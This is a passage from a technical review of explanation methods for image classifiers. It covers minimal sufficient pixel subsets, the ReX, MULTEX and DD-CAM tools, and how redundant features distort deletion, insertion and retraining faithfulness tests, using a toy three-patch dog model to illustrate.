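An older version counts from the full image instead. There, responsibility is $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest actual cause that contains the feature. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, state this version. For the three patches, the two versions can be worked out for several thresholds above which the toy model outputs "dog":

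| Threshold | Minimal sufficient subsets | Responsibility in ReX (a, b, c) | Older responsibility (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | {a}, {b}, {c} | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 0.5 | {a}, {b} | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 0.9 | {a, c}, {b, c} | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both versions rank the ears first and give the tail a score of zero, whereas the redundancy ranking puts the tail first. At 0.9, the ReX version ranks all three patches equally, while the older version ranks the tail first because the model cannot reach 0.9 without it.

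The versions also give different scores to copies of a feature. With $k$ interchangeable ears and a threshold of 0.5, the older responsibility is $1/k$ for each ear, the same dilution that affects Shapley values. The ReX responsibility stays at 1 however many ears there are, but it depends on how one divides the image. If an ear consists of four patches and the model needs all four to recognise it, each patch has a ReX responsibility of 1/4.

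The algorithm does not quite follow the definition. Chockler and colleagues describe it in words as finding the number $k$ of other blocks of pixels one has to mask before masking this block changes the label. The block then gets $1/(k+1)$. For an ear at a threshold of 0.5, $k$ is 1 because the other ear has to be masked first, so the algorithm gives 1/2 where the definition gives 1. The algorithm's approach is similar to that of *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021), an earlier publication of part of the work, which defines causes by contingencies of this kind. Chockler and colleagues call the algorithm an approximation, but this gap would remain even if it tested every combination of pixels.

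### How ReX searches, and how large its explanations are

Checking whether a set of pixels is an exact explanation is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method, and ReX approximates instead. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on the combinations of visible and masked rectangles. It cuts each rectangle that carries responsibility into four again, and repeats this until a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or all four pieces score the same. When the label depends on two rectangles together, ReX keeps one fully visible while it subdivides the other. It runs the whole procedure from 20 random starting cuts and averages the results into a map of responsibility. It then adds pixels to a blank image, from the highest responsibility down, until the original label returns.

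The last step can keep pixels that the label doesn't need. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and all three patches tie. If ReX added both ears first, the score would reach only 0.7, so the search would add the tail and return all three patches, although one ear and the tail are enough. Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019) extract explanations in the same way with their earlier tool, DeepCover, and acknowledge in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* that the result may not be minimal. They expect the excess to be small, and they cite evidence that people prefer explanations with some redundancy.

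Chockler and colleagues report that explanations average between 3 and 5 per cent of the image. Their detailed results support this for two of the three models they tested, ResNet50 and ConvNext, which are convolutional networks, but not for the vision transformer (ViT), which compares patches with one another through attention:

| Average size, % of image | ResNet50 | ConvNext | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
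| ImageNet | 3.3 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| VOC2012 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 22.1 |
| ECSSD | 4.2 | 3.6 | 20.1 |
| Photobombing | 3.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 |

The last dataset consists of ImageNet photographs with artificial patches laid over them in places that do not change the label. Chockler and colleagues applied the same final step to the rankings of other tools. On ImageNet with ResNet50, restoring the label took 4.9 per cent of the image with the Grad-CAM ranking, 6.5 per cent with LIME and 66.9 per cent with KernelSHAP. The comparison favours ReX because it ranks pixels by how few of them restore the label. The KernelSHAP figure is weak evidence against Shapley values themselves, since the tools ran with default settings and a poor estimate of those values would give a poor ranking.

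### A subset can be sufficient and still fragile

A small explanation may preserve a model's label but little of its confidence. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a photograph that a ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. The minimal sufficient subset gets the same label with a confidence of 0.04, which can be enough to rank first when the total is divided among a thousand classes.

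Uncovering more of the original photograph can also change the label. In another example, a small set of pixels is enough for the network to output "ladybug", its label for the full image. When Kelly and Chockler uncovered a few more pixels of the same photograph (10 according to their caption, 20 according to their text), the label became "adolescent newt". Image classifiers therefore need not be monotone even at the level of labels, and "sufficient" means only that the pixels are enough with everything else masked. This can't happen in the three-patch example, because adding a patch never lowers the score.

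Kelly and Chockler respond with a stricter kind of explanation. A complete explanation is a set of pixels that is sufficient for the label on its own and whose removal from the full image changes the label, with an optional minimum confidence $\delta$. A 1-complete explanation must also reach the confidence of the original image. For the washbasin, a complete explanation had a confidence of 0.757, higher than the full photograph's, and masking it changed the label to "toilet seat". A 1-complete explanation took up 82 per cent of the image. The extra pixels, which Kelly and Chockler call adjustment pixels, lowered the confidence back to 0.6, even though the network also labelled them "washbasin" on their own.

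For the toy model with a threshold of 0.5, the complete explanation is {a, b}, because both ears alone score 0.7 and the score drops to 0.3 without them. The 1-complete explanation is all three patches, which makes the tail an adjustment patch. This division shows that the label depends on the ears and that the tail only changes the score. However, a complete explanation does not show whether the model needs both ears or just one, since a model that labels the photograph "dog" only when it sees both ears would have the same complete explanation.

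### Are pixels causally independent?

The simple form of the ReX definition depends on the assumption that pixels are causally independent, meaning that changing some of them does not change the others. Chockler and Halpern prove that, under this assumption and a few milder ones, every minimal sufficient set contains part of an actual cause, so no separate test of causation is needed.

In their counterexample, the variables are not independent. Variable A always copies variable B, and the outcome occurs if either is 1. Setting A to 1 is sufficient for the outcome, yet A is not part of any actual cause. Changing B also changes A, so changing B alone prevents the outcome, and B alone is the cause. Masking one of the dog's ears leaves the other in place, so both ears count as parts of a cause. If one ear were a copy of the other in this causal sense, only the original would count.

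Chockler and colleagues defend the assumption for photographs. A cat's ear usually appears with a cat's eye, but they argue that this is a correlation between pixels and not a causal link, since painting over the ear in an image file doesn't change the pixels of the eye. They also point to photographs in which an object blocks part of the view, which are valid images whose visible pixels are the same as they would be without the obstruction. They concede that the assumption may fail for models that claim to learn causes, such as concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-chosen concepts and then the label. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening add that it fails for tabular and spectral data.

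The reply correctly describes what masking does to a file, and ReX needs nothing more to compute its explanations, but the reply gives less support to the results. A photograph with one object blocking the view still looks like the training data, but a black image with 3 per cent of its pixels visible does not, so the usual drawback of baseline removal remains.

### How many sufficient subsets one image can have

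The toy model has two minimal sufficient subsets at a threshold of 0.5 and three at 0.2. In general, no minimal sufficient subset can contain another, since the larger one would then not be minimal. Sperner's theorem, a result in combinatorics, limits how many sets of $n$ features can coexist under that rule:

$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}.$$

For three patches the limit is 3, which the toy model reaches at a threshold of 0.2. For the 196 features of an MNIST digit it is about $5.7 \times 10^{57}$. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening show that an image classifier can reach the limit. Their example classifier checks whether at least half of the pixels are green, so on a completely green image every set of half the pixels is a minimal sufficient subset.

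MULTEX searches for a few sets of pixels that are each enough for the model to give the original label. It starts from ReX's responsibility map and places a circular "searchlight" at a random position. If the pixels under the circle are enough for the original label, MULTEX trims them with the ReX procedure and stores the result. If not, it enlarges the circle a few times and then moves it towards areas of higher average responsibility. After several searchlights, it keeps as many sets as possible without letting any two overlap by more than a chosen amount.

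With ResNet50 on 3,923 ImageNet photographs and no overlap allowed between subsets, MULTEX found at least two sufficient subsets in about 92 per cent of the photographs and at least three in about 74 per cent. When each subset had to reach 90 per cent of the original confidence, the share with at least two fell to about 48 per cent. The subsets covered about 8 per cent of the image on average. So in many photographs the network could have reached its label from either of two regions with no pixel in common, as the toy model does with the ears. The drop to 48 per cent indicates that some of this redundancy applies only to the label and not to the model's confidence in it.

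An older tool, SAG, which searches combinations of squares on a 7 by 7 grid, found two or more subsets in about 30 per cent of the photographs at the same confidence level. SAG accepts a subset whenever the original label stays above a threshold, even if another label scores higher. With the threshold near zero, the original label ranked first in only 2 per cent of SAG's explanations on ImageNet, and in one it ranked 831st out of 1,000.

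Requiring subsets not to overlap hides some redundancy. At a threshold of 0.9, the toy model's two subsets, {a, c} and {b, c}, both include the tail. A search for non-overlapping subsets would return only one of them, so a reader would not learn that the ears are interchangeable.

### Sufficient subsets that make no sense to people

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used minimal sufficient subsets to examine what standard image benchmarks teach a network. They removed pixels one at a time by replacing them with the average value of the data, always choosing the pixel whose removal reduced the model's confidence least. On CIFAR-10, three kinds of convolutional network kept 99 per cent confidence with, on average, less than 5 per cent of the pixels. With a faster version of the method that uses gradients, a network trained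 on ImageNet kept 90 per cent confidence with about 9 per cent of the pixels.

Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a model finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. The pixels left in their images rarely showed the object. For a pizza, they followed the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Four people who classified 100 CIFAR-10 images with only 5 per cent of the pixels left got 19.2 per cent right on average. Guessing would get 10 per cent, and people get about 94 per cent on full images.

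Carter and colleagues then tested whether the patterns came from the data or from the trained network. A new ResNet20, trained and tested only on the 5 per cent pixel subsets, reached 92.49 per cent accuracy, against 92.52 per cent for networks that saw full images. With 5 per cent of the pixels chosen at random, accuracy was about 50 per cent. On ImageNet, a network trained on 10 per cent subsets reached 71.4 per cent, against about 77 per cent for the original on full images. They conclude that the subsets contain real statistical signals, which a network can exploit without learning what the objects look like.

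These accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The original network processed the full image before the search chose which pixels to keep, so the choice itself can encode the network's prediction. A new network could learn to infer the label partly from the positions of the kept pixels, which would also explain why accuracy on the subsets is almost identical to the original network's. The random subsets don't rule this out, because their positions carry no information about the label.

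The experiments also test whether pixels are sufficient, not whether they are necessary. A scattered 5 per cent of a picture can be enough for the network to label it "dog" while the other 95 per cent is also enough. To show that the network needs the 5 per cent, one would have to cover those pixels and see the label change. Carter and colleagues' results suggest a great deal of redundancy. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8 per cent of the subsets found for the first, compared with 94.8 per cent for the first network itself. Two search algorithms also found different valid subsets for the same network. For ResNet20, many of the surviving pixels were along the bottom edge because of how the search broke ties, so a picture of one such subset could easily mislead someone into thinking that the network relies on the bottom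 edge.

### Minimal sufficient sets inside the network

In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) search for sufficient sets among a network's internal units instead of the image's pixels. The units are the feature maps in the last convolutional layer, or the patch tokens that enter a vision transformer's last block. They switch a unit off by setting it to zero, which they regard as a more natural baseline than a black or grey patch in the image.

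The search comes from delta debugging, which programmers use to find the smallest input that still crashes a program. It splits the units into halves and switches off each half in turn. If the label stays the same, it discards that half and starts again on the rest. If switching off either half changes the label, it splits the units more finely, until it tests them one by one. The result is 1-minimal, meaning that switching off any single remaining unit changes the label. This is weaker than the ReX definition, which requires that no smaller subset keep the label. DD-CAM then weights each remaining unit by how much the score drops without it and combines the units into a heat map.

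When several sets would each suffice, DD-CAM returns only one. If the three patches were the units and the threshold were 0.5, the search would drop the tail, then drop the left ear because the right one remains, and return {b}. If it had tested the right ear first, it would have returned {a}. Either way, the heat map would show one ear but not that the other would also have sufficed.

For networks whose last layer adds up the units' contributions, Khadka and colleagues test each unit only once, reasoning that the units don't interact. They state that the result is still 1-minimal, but additive scores don't guarantee this when the test is whether the label stays the same. Suppose the predicted class's lead over its rival is a constant −1.5 plus the contributions of three units, +1, −2 and +3, which gives a lead of 0.5. The search keeps the +1 unit, because the lead would be −0.5 without it.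 It then drops the −2 unit, which raises the lead to 2.5, and keeps the +3 unit. The +1 unit is now unnecessary, since the lead would be 1.5 without it, but the search doesn't test it again.

Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven related heat-map methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks. DD-CAM scored best in 15 of 18 comparisons (six measures for each of three groups of networks). They also tested it on 1,000 chest X-rays where radiologists had drawn a box around the abnormal area. DD-CAM's region scored 0.263 for overlap with the box, and the best competitor scored 0.181, where 1 is a perfect match. These results suggest that leaving out dispensable units makes heat maps more focused. But the X-ray test measures agreement with radiologists, and a network could have relied on something else in the image.

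### Several sets or one ranking

The main argument for reporting sets of features is that a ranking cannot show whether a model needs two features together or only one of them. If one classifier needs both ears and another needs either ear, the Shapley value gives each ear half of the score in both cases, so the rankings are the same. The minimal sufficient subsets differ. The first classifier has one, {left ear, right ear}, and the second has two, {left ear} and {right ear}.

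A set of explanations can also reveal errors that a single explanation would miss. In one of Chockler, Kelly and Kroening's examples, a ResNet50 labels a photograph "tennis racket", and MULTEX finds three sufficient subsets. Two overlap the racket and have a confidence of about 0.23. The third is part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. A tool that stopped after one of the first two would have missed the shorts, and its explanation would have looked correct.

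Sun and colleagues had taken the opposite view in 2019, writing that multiple explanations "do not necessarily provide better insight into the decision process". The tennis player example is a good reply, and Hana Chockler and Daniel Kroening, who co-wrote that remark, also worked on MULTEX. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening also cite a user study in which people who saw several explanations became more confident in the classification. The study carries less weight because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people's reactions are not evidence of faithfulness.

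A more serious objection is that there may be far too many sets to read. Separate subsets are manageable, because fewer than 2 per cent of the ImageNet photographs had more than six. But only overlapping subsets can show that the ears are interchangeable when the tail is also necessary, and there can be an enormous number of them. A formula can sometimes shorten the list. At a threshold of 0.9, "(a or b) and c" covers both of the toy model's subsets, though the formula for a real network with hundreds of features is unlikely to be short.

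Computing time matters less than one might expect. MULTEX takes about 15 seconds per image and ReX takes 6, while Grad-CAM is almost instant. The redundancy ranking isn't quick to compute either.

Unlike a list of sets, a ranking covers every patch, fits into one picture and lets a reader compare patches that belong to no reported set. ReX produces both, since it extracts its sets from a ranking of all the pixels. For a photograph of starfish, its responsibility map has four separate peaks, and the pixels around any one of them are enough for the label. Deleting pixels in order of responsibility removes all four only after many deletions, so Chockler and colleagues argue that a high deletion score on such an image does not indicate a poor explanation.

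## How deletion and insertion tests behave when features are redundant

Chockler and colleagues distrust the deletion score for the starfish, which comes from one of the two most common tests of an image explanation. A deletion curve records the model's score as one covers features, starting with the highest ranked. An insertion curve starts with an image made entirely of baseline values and records the score as one uncovers features in the same order. Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both tests in 2018, in the paper that introduced RISE, which scores pixels by running the model on the image under many random masks. When an image contains copies of a feature, the two curves can favour opposite rankings.

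### What each curve tests

Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked of $d$ features. The usual summary of each curve is its area, which amounts to adding up the scores after every step:

$$\mathrm{Del} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} u(D \setminus T_k), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} u(T_k).$$

Most papers divide the area by $d$, which gives the average score along the curve. A good ranking should have a low deletion area and a high insertion area.

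A low deletion area is evidence that the top-ranked features are jointly necessary, because the rest of the image cannot produce the score without them. A high insertion area is evidence that they are sufficient on their own. Redundant features can be sufficient without being necessary. In the toy model, for example, one ear is enough, so neither ear is necessary.

Some researchers also cover the lowest-ranked features first, to test whether the score stays high without them. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) run this test alongside the highest-first one and measure the classifier's accuracy. But with the same baseline, covering the lowest-ranked features until $k$ remain gives the same image as the $k$-th step of insertion. The lowest-first curve is then the insertion curve read backwards, and the two sums differ only by $u(D) - u(\varnothing)$. In practice,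 the baselines often differ. According to Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, the standard choice is black for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion.

### The three patches in every order

The ears are interchangeable, so the three patches have only three different orders:

| Order | Which method gives it | Deletion, score after each step | Sum | Insertion, score after each step | Sum |
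|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | Shapley value | 1.0, 0.3, 0 | 1.3 | 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 2.4 |
| c, a, b | redundancy ranking, leave-one-out | 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 1.4 | 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 2.3 |
| a, c, b | greedy search on $u$ | 1.0, 0.7, 0 | 1.7 | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 | 2.7 |

The order a, c, b is the best for insertion and the worst for deletion. The insertion score is highest when one ear and the tail appear as early as possible and the second ear appears last. When the features are deleted in the same order, the second ear keeps the score at 0.7 until the final step.

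The redundancy order does worse than the Shapley order on both curves. Each change in the score carries over into every later step, so earlier changes have a larger effect on the sum. In deletion, the redundancy order covers the tail in the first step instead of the third, so the drop of 0.3 applies to two more steps and lowers the sum by 0.6. But it covers the second ear in the third step instead of the second, so the drop of 0.7 applies to one fewer step and raises the sum by 0.7. The sum is therefore 0.1 higher, and lower is better in deletion. In insertion, where higher is better, the signs are reversed and the sum is 0.1 lower.

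The result depends on how much each part is worth. If the ears were worth 0.6 together and the tail 0.4, putting the tail first would score better on both curves, with 1.2 against 1.4 for deletion and 2.4 against 2.2 for insertion. The Shapley value would also put the tail first, since each ear would get only 0.3. In general, if $k$ interchangeable ears are worth $w$ together and the tail is worth $v$, putting all the ears first scores better on both curves when $w > kv$. The Shapley value ranks the ears first under the same condition. In this toy model, the redundancy ranking can therefore match the Shapley ranking on the curves but never beat it.

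The Shapley order has an insertion sum of 2.4 and the redundancy order 2.3, both below the 2.47 average for a random order of the three patches. A method that gives the ears equal scores always puts them next to each other, while a random order puts the tail between them a third of the time. So a method can score worse on insertion because it correctly shows that the model responds to two patches in the same way.

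Some papers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area and call the result faithfulness. The differences here are 1.1 for the Shapley order, 1.0 for the greedy order and 0.9 for the redundancy order. Up to a constant, this difference is the sum over the ranking's steps of the objective $F$, which rewards regions both for restoring the prediction and for destroying it when removed. That explains why greedy search on $F$ also chose a, b, c.

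The comparison changes if we track the label instead of the score. Suppose the label is "dog" when $u$ is above 0.5, and we cover the lowest-ranked patches first. With the Shapley and greedy orders, the label stays "dog" until the last patch is covered. The redundancy order covers the tail last, so the label changes one step earlier, when only the tail is visible and the score is 0.3.

### A flat stretch and a sudden drop

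The shape of a deletion curve contains information that the area under it does not. If the top seven features in the ranking are interchangeable ears, covering the first six leaves the score at 1.0, and covering the seventh lowers it to 0.3. A flat stretch followed by a sudden drop is therefore a sign of redundancy, but several other things can produce the same shape.

A deletion curve that stays flat and then drops can mean that the features are redundant or that the ranking is bad. Suppose a photograph shows seven dog ears, and the model's score stays at 1.0 as long as one is visible. If the heat map ranks the ears first, the score drops only when the seventh is covered. The curve is identical if there is only one ear and the heat map ranks six patches of sky above it. To tell the cases apart, one can cover only the patch that caused the drop. The score falls if that patch has no copies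 and stays the same if it does. One can also uncover an earlier patch after the drop. Uncovering any of the ears brings the score back to 1.0, while uncovering a patch of sky doesn't change it.

The flat stretch can also come from the way a network turns its raw scores into probabilities. Suppose four different parts of a dog each add 3 to the raw-score lead of "dog" over the only other class, and the lead is −4 with no parts visible. Covering the parts one at a time lowers the lead from 8 to 5, 2, −1 and −4, and the probability of "dog" from 0.9997 to 0.99, 0.88, 0.27 and 0.02. The small early drops in probability resemble redundancy, although each part makes a large difference when few others are visible. Plotting the lead instead of the probability shows a steady fall, whereas true copies would leave the lead flat as well.

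A third possibility is that the network tolerates a certain amount of masking and then breaks down, whichever patches one covers. As a control, one can cover random patches instead. If the score collapses after the same number of patches, the amount of masking explains the drop better than the choice of patches does.

The sudden drop that suggests redundancy is visible only in the deletion curves of single images. If the last copy of a feature is deleted at step 3 in one photograph and at step 20 in another, the average of a thousand such curves slopes down smoothly. A table of mean areas under the curves does not show their shape.

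### How the baseline changes the result

The most direct objection to these tests is that the best-scoring attribution method depends on the baseline. Picard and colleagues computed deletion areas for more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, using baselines that included noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The ranking changed so much between baselines that someone could choose one to favour a particular method.

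The researchers found a much more stable ranking for insertion, using 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations, but they don't regard this as a strength. They measured how unusual each masked image was for the network by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion area came from steps where the image was unlike the training data. Insertion starts from pure baseline, so it favours methods that quickly restore an image familiar to the network. Deletion starts from the original photograph and accumulates most of its area while the image still looks familiar. For a vision transformer, the insertion ranking was also somewhat unstable.

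In 2024, Stefan Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area so that the ranking would no longer depend on the baseline. Picard and colleagues tested this difference with 10 baselines and 12 methods and found that it still did. They suggest that the earlier results looked stable because that study used only baselines that remove little information.

The dependence arises even in a linear model, which Picard and colleagues analyse. The model's score is the sum of each pixel's value $x_i$ times a weight $w_i$, plus a constant. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the score by $w_i x_i$, so the best order for deletion starts with the largest $w_i x_i$. Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients both give this order. If the pixel is instead removed by adding random noise between 0 and 1, its value no longer matters, and the best order depends only on the weights.

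According to their proposition for noise, the best order starts with the largest weight, as in a map of plain gradients, but a sign error reverses the order. Adding noise with a mean of 0.5 to pixel $i$ raises the expected score by $0.5\,w_i$, so starting with the largest weights gives the highest deletion area, which is the worst result. For example, take two pixels with values 0.2 and 0.9 and weights 1 and 3. With the zero baseline, starting with the second pixel gives the lower sum of scores (0.2 against 2.7), while with noise, starting with the first does (8.3 against 9.3). Their main point still holds, because the best orders for the two baselines are still opposite.

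Redundancy makes the problem worse because the evidence left in several copies can add up. In the continuous version of the toy model, the ears contribute $0.7\min(1, x_a + x_b)$ and the tail $0.3\,x_c$. Suppose that blurring a patch leaves half of its evidence, so each $x$ falls from 1 to 0.5. Two blurred ears then count as one whole ear, and the ear term stays at 0.7 whether one or both ears are blurred. The deletion sums become 2.85 for the Shapley order, 2.70 for the greedy order and 2.55 for the redundancy order. The redundancy order now scores best of the three, although it scored worse than the Shapley order with the original baseline.

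The Shapley order does worse here because it was computed with a different baseline than the test uses. Shapley values computed with the blur would be 0 for each ear and 0.15 for the tail, so they would also rank the tail first. Each baseline defines its own utility function, so testing a ranking with a different baseline from the one that produced it partly measures how well the two baselines agree.

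Using several baselines reduces the risk of an arbitrary result. Schinagl and colleagues average all their areas over black, mean-colour and blurred baselines. Møller and colleagues compared three explanation methods on one network with black, noise and blur baselines. The difference between the insertion and deletion areas for their own method ranged from 0.26 to 0.47, but the order of the three methods never changed. However, they compared far fewer methods than Picard and colleagues did, and the best one had been trained on the same three kinds of baseline.

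### Masked images and retraining

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the problem that masked images look unlike the training data. ROAR covers the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the covered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on covered images, a large drop in accuracy should mean that the covered pixels held information the network needed.

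Redundancy also affects ROAR, because the retrained network can learn from the remaining copies. A faithful map of the boat classifier ranks the left-hand water patch p first. If we cover p in every photograph and train a new model, that model learns to use the matching right-hand patch q and makes the same predictions. After this first removal, ROAR would rate the faithful map no better than one that ranks the sky first. Accuracy falls only once both p and q are covered, so a map that ranks both patches highly does better, even though the original classifier does not use q.

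Retraining therefore tests whether the ranked pixels hold information about the label that the rest of the image lacks, which is a property of the data. ROAR covers larger and larger shares of the image, which can eventually remove every copy of a redundant feature, but accuracy stays flat until the last copy is gone, like the deletion curve for the ears.

The new network can also learn from the mask itself, because the positions of the covered pixels may reveal the class. The networks trained on 5 per cent of the pixels in the overinterpretation experiments had the same weakness. In 2022, Yao Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD ("remove and debias"), which avoids the retraining. It fills each covered pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the mask hard to detect and the images less strange. But the second ear is still in the photograph, so the deletion curve stays flat when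 the first is removed.

### Does a low deletion score say anything about the explanation?

The starfish image has four sufficient subsets, which affect its insertion and deletion areas differently. The ReX map has an insertion area of 0.97, which suggests an excellent explanation, but a deletion area of 0.32, which suggests a mediocre one. For a photograph of a bison with a single peak of responsibility, ReX gets a deletion area of 0.1. Chockler and colleagues conclude that a low deletion area reflects the model and the image more than the quality of the explanation.

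The toy model supports them on this point. The best possible average deletion score would be 0.15 if the dog had only one ear, but it is 0.43 with two. No improvement in the explanation can close that gap, so comparing deletion areas between photographs, or between models, is little help in judging the maps. Several maps of one photograph for one model can be compared, because the number of copies is the same for every map. The three orders of the toy model get 1.3, 1.4 and 1.7, and those differences come only from the ranking.

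Their other argument, which is harder to answer, is that if an image has several sufficient subsets, a map can get a low deletion area only if its ranking beyond the first subset is close to random, so that the deletions break up the other subsets. Their results fit this. On ImageNet with ResNet50, GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, had the lowest deletion area, 0.098, but its ranking needed 28.6 per cent of the image to restore the label. ReX had a deletion area of 0.340 but needed only 3.3 per cent.

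*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) reports a similar pattern with different explanation methods. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients had both the lowest deletion area (0.065) and the lowest insertion area (0.154) of the methods tested. Covering scattered pixels damages texture across the whole image, including every copy of a redundant feature, and makes the image unlike those the network was trained on. Scattered maps keep this advantage in deletion tests even when the maps compared are of the same photograph, but covering whole patches instead of single pixels should reduce it.

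Chockler and colleagues prefer to judge explanations by their size, their insertion curves and their overlap with human-drawn outlines of the object. Overlap with these outlines measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The next experiments show that insertion also has problems.

### Training explanations to score well on the curves

If the deletion and insertion curves measure faithfulness, one could look for the ranking that scores best on them. But a small change to a heat map usually doesn't change the sorted order of the features, so the gradient needed for training is zero. Schinagl and colleagues replace the sort with a soft version, in which each region belongs partly to several ranks. The resulting masks cover each region to some degree, so the areas under the curves change smoothly with the map.

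AHA is a separate network trained to draw heat maps for a fixed vision transformer. Its training lowers the area under the deletion curve and raises the area under the insertion curve, with equal weight on each. A network that could choose single pixels was expected to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, so the training ranks the cells of a grid, varies the grid's size and position at random, and penalises isolated peaks.

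On ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, AHA had a deletion area of 0.138 and an insertion area of 0.611. TIS, an existing method that removes groups of patches, had 0.142 and 0.638. After three further training steps on each photograph, AHA reached 0.122 and 0.649. AHA takes 0.016 seconds to produce a map, or about half a second with the extra steps, while TIS takes 1.2 seconds.

Møller and colleagues use a similar idea in Ranking-NEM (Ra-NEM). For each training image, they pick a random number $k$, keep the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, replace the rest with black, blur or noise, and train a small network to keep the model's score high. The difference between the areas under Ra-NEM's insertion and deletion curves averaged 0.494 over four classifiers and 1,000 photographs, compared with 0.422 for RISE. Ra-NEM came first on three of the classifiers and fifth on VGG16, an older convolutional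 network.

They justify the method with an assumption they call monotonicity, that the best set of $n$ features to keep always lies inside the best set of $n+1$. This differs from the monotone $u$ of the earlier sections. They prove that, under this assumption, the ranking with the highest insertion area gives the best set of every size, but they concede that the assumption is "arguably unrealistic for many real world models".

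The toy model meets this condition, because the best patch to keep is an ear and the best pair to keep is an ear and the tail. But the proof does not apply to ordinary deletion, which covers the highest-ranked patches first. Møller and colleagues say that it does because the insertion and deletion curves are equivalent, but their formula for deletion covers the lowest-ranked features first, which is insertion in reverse. In ordinary deletion, covering the tail lowers the toy model's score more than covering any other single patch, but the best pair to cover is the two ears. The best single patch is not in the best pair, so no ranking can be the best at every step of deletion.

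The two training methods would therefore rank the three patches differently. Ra-NEM's objective always keeps the top-ranked pixels visible, so its best ranking is left ear, tail, right ear. AHA's objective counts both areas equally, so its best ranking is the two ears followed by the tail. The choice between these rankings depends on the objective, not on any fact about the model.

### High scores by another route

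Zhang and McMillan optimised the insertion curve to find out which heat maps score well on it. For each image, their method, EQO, adjusts five nested masks, covering between 10 and 90 per cent of the image, to keep the score for the original class as high as possible. It then averages the masks to produce the heat map. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, EQO reached an insertion area of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method, but its maps were noisy and fragmented.

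They then checked whether the model scored the partly covered images in the same way as the original. They switched off channels in the last block of features before the classifier's output, one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability for the original photograph had halved. Then they measured the insertion area again with those channels off. The ratio of the new area to the old one, called $\rho$, is low if the map's score depends on the same features as the original prediction.

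| ResNet50 on ImageNet | Insertion area | Deletion area | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.43 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.38 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.42 |

EQO kept 82 per cent of its insertion area when Zhang and McMillan switched off the channels that had supported the original prediction. They call this pathway rerouting, because the covered image reaches the class through features that the original prediction did not depend on. Switching off the same number of random channels hardly changed the area for any method. In another test, they asked EQO to produce a particular class from a completely black image. It did so in 97 per cent of cases with ResNet50, so the pattern of the mask itself must have supplied the evidence.

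Their remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would push the network's internal activations further from their values on the original photograph. With the strictest version, shown in the table, the insertion area falls most of the way back to that of ordinary methods, $\rho$ returns to the normal range, and the black image produces the requested class in only 0.1 per cent of cases.

EQO also had a worse deletion area than the existing methods on ResNet50, which Zhang and McMillan present as a complementary result. This is weak evidence of rerouting, because the best insertion order was also the worst deletion order for the three patches, even though nothing unusual happens inside the model there. The $\rho$ test and the black images are much stronger evidence.

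Redundancy complicates the $\rho$ test too. One version of the toy model checks the left ear first and the right ear only if the left is missing. If a map ranks the right ear first, the test shows the model an image with only that ear, and the model reaches 0.7 through a computation it did not run on the full photograph. This fits the definition of rerouting, even though the right ear is enough for the model. Whether this rerouting counts as a fault depends on whether "use" means being sufficient or contributing to the original computation.

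The search for channels is itself a deletion test, so redundant features can distort its results too. If the network had one channel for each ear and one for the tail, the search would switch off the tail's channel first, because switching off either ear's channel alone would change nothing.

Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that $\rho$ can rank methods but has no threshold at which a map becomes unfaithful. $\rho$ also works less well for the vision transformer they tested, where they hid image patches instead of channels. On that model, EQO got 0.453, while two established methods got 0.467 and 0.462. On the black images, EQO still differed clearly from its corrected version, at 99.5 per cent against 0.1 per cent.

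The experiment does not show that AHA or Ra-NEM reroute. Both train one network on many photographs instead of optimising each mask separately, and AHA covers whole regions. AHA's gain over the best existing method is also small, while EQO's is very large, although the two experiments used different classifiers. Schinagl and colleagues checked AHA with ROAD and with outlines of the objects, and Møller and colleagues checked that scrambling the classifier's weights changes Ra-NEM's maps. These checks are sensible, but none measures whether the covered images go through the same internal computation as the originals. The $\rho$ test and the black images would be easy to add. AHA's extra training steps on each photograph deserve particular attention because they make it more like EQO.

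### A test for pairs of features

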